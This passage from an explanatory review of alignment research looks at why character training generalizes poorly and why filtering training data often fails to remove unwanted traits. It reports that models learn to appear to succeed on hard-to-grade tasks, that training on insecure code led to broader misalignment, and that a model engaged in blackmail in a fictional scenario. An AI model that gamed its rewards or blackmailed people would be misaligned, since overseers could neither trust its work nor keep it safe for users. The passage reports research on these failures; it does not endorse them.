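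Other evidence is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes on behalf of a team at Anthropic that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the most direct training generalized poorly. Lindsey's assessment is seven months newer and covers more than one kind of test, so it is a better guide to what usually happens, while the advice experiment shows what well-chosen data can achieve.

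Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) attributes much of the remaining misbehaviour to reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade, where a model can be rewarded for appearing to succeed. It reports that training a model's character does not overcome these incentives in practice. A 2026 OpenAI paper on beneficial behaviour cites research in which models that learned a narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, became misaligned more generally.

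Removing bad examples from the training data often fails to stop this. Engels and Nanda (2026, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*) studied unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini model, including confusion about the date and blackmail in the same kind of fictional scenario. The model had been trained on responses from another model, its teacher. For certain small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's responses with those of a different model removed both traits, but deleting the prompts did not.

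After examples are deleted, the model's output on those prompts depends on its default behavior and on what the remaining examples teach. Adding new responses to those prompts lets training correct the output directly, as placing the coins randomly did in CoinRun. But Engels and Nanda still don't know which examples, or which properties of them, pass on the traits after filtering, so they can't yet predict from a dataset which traits a model will learn.
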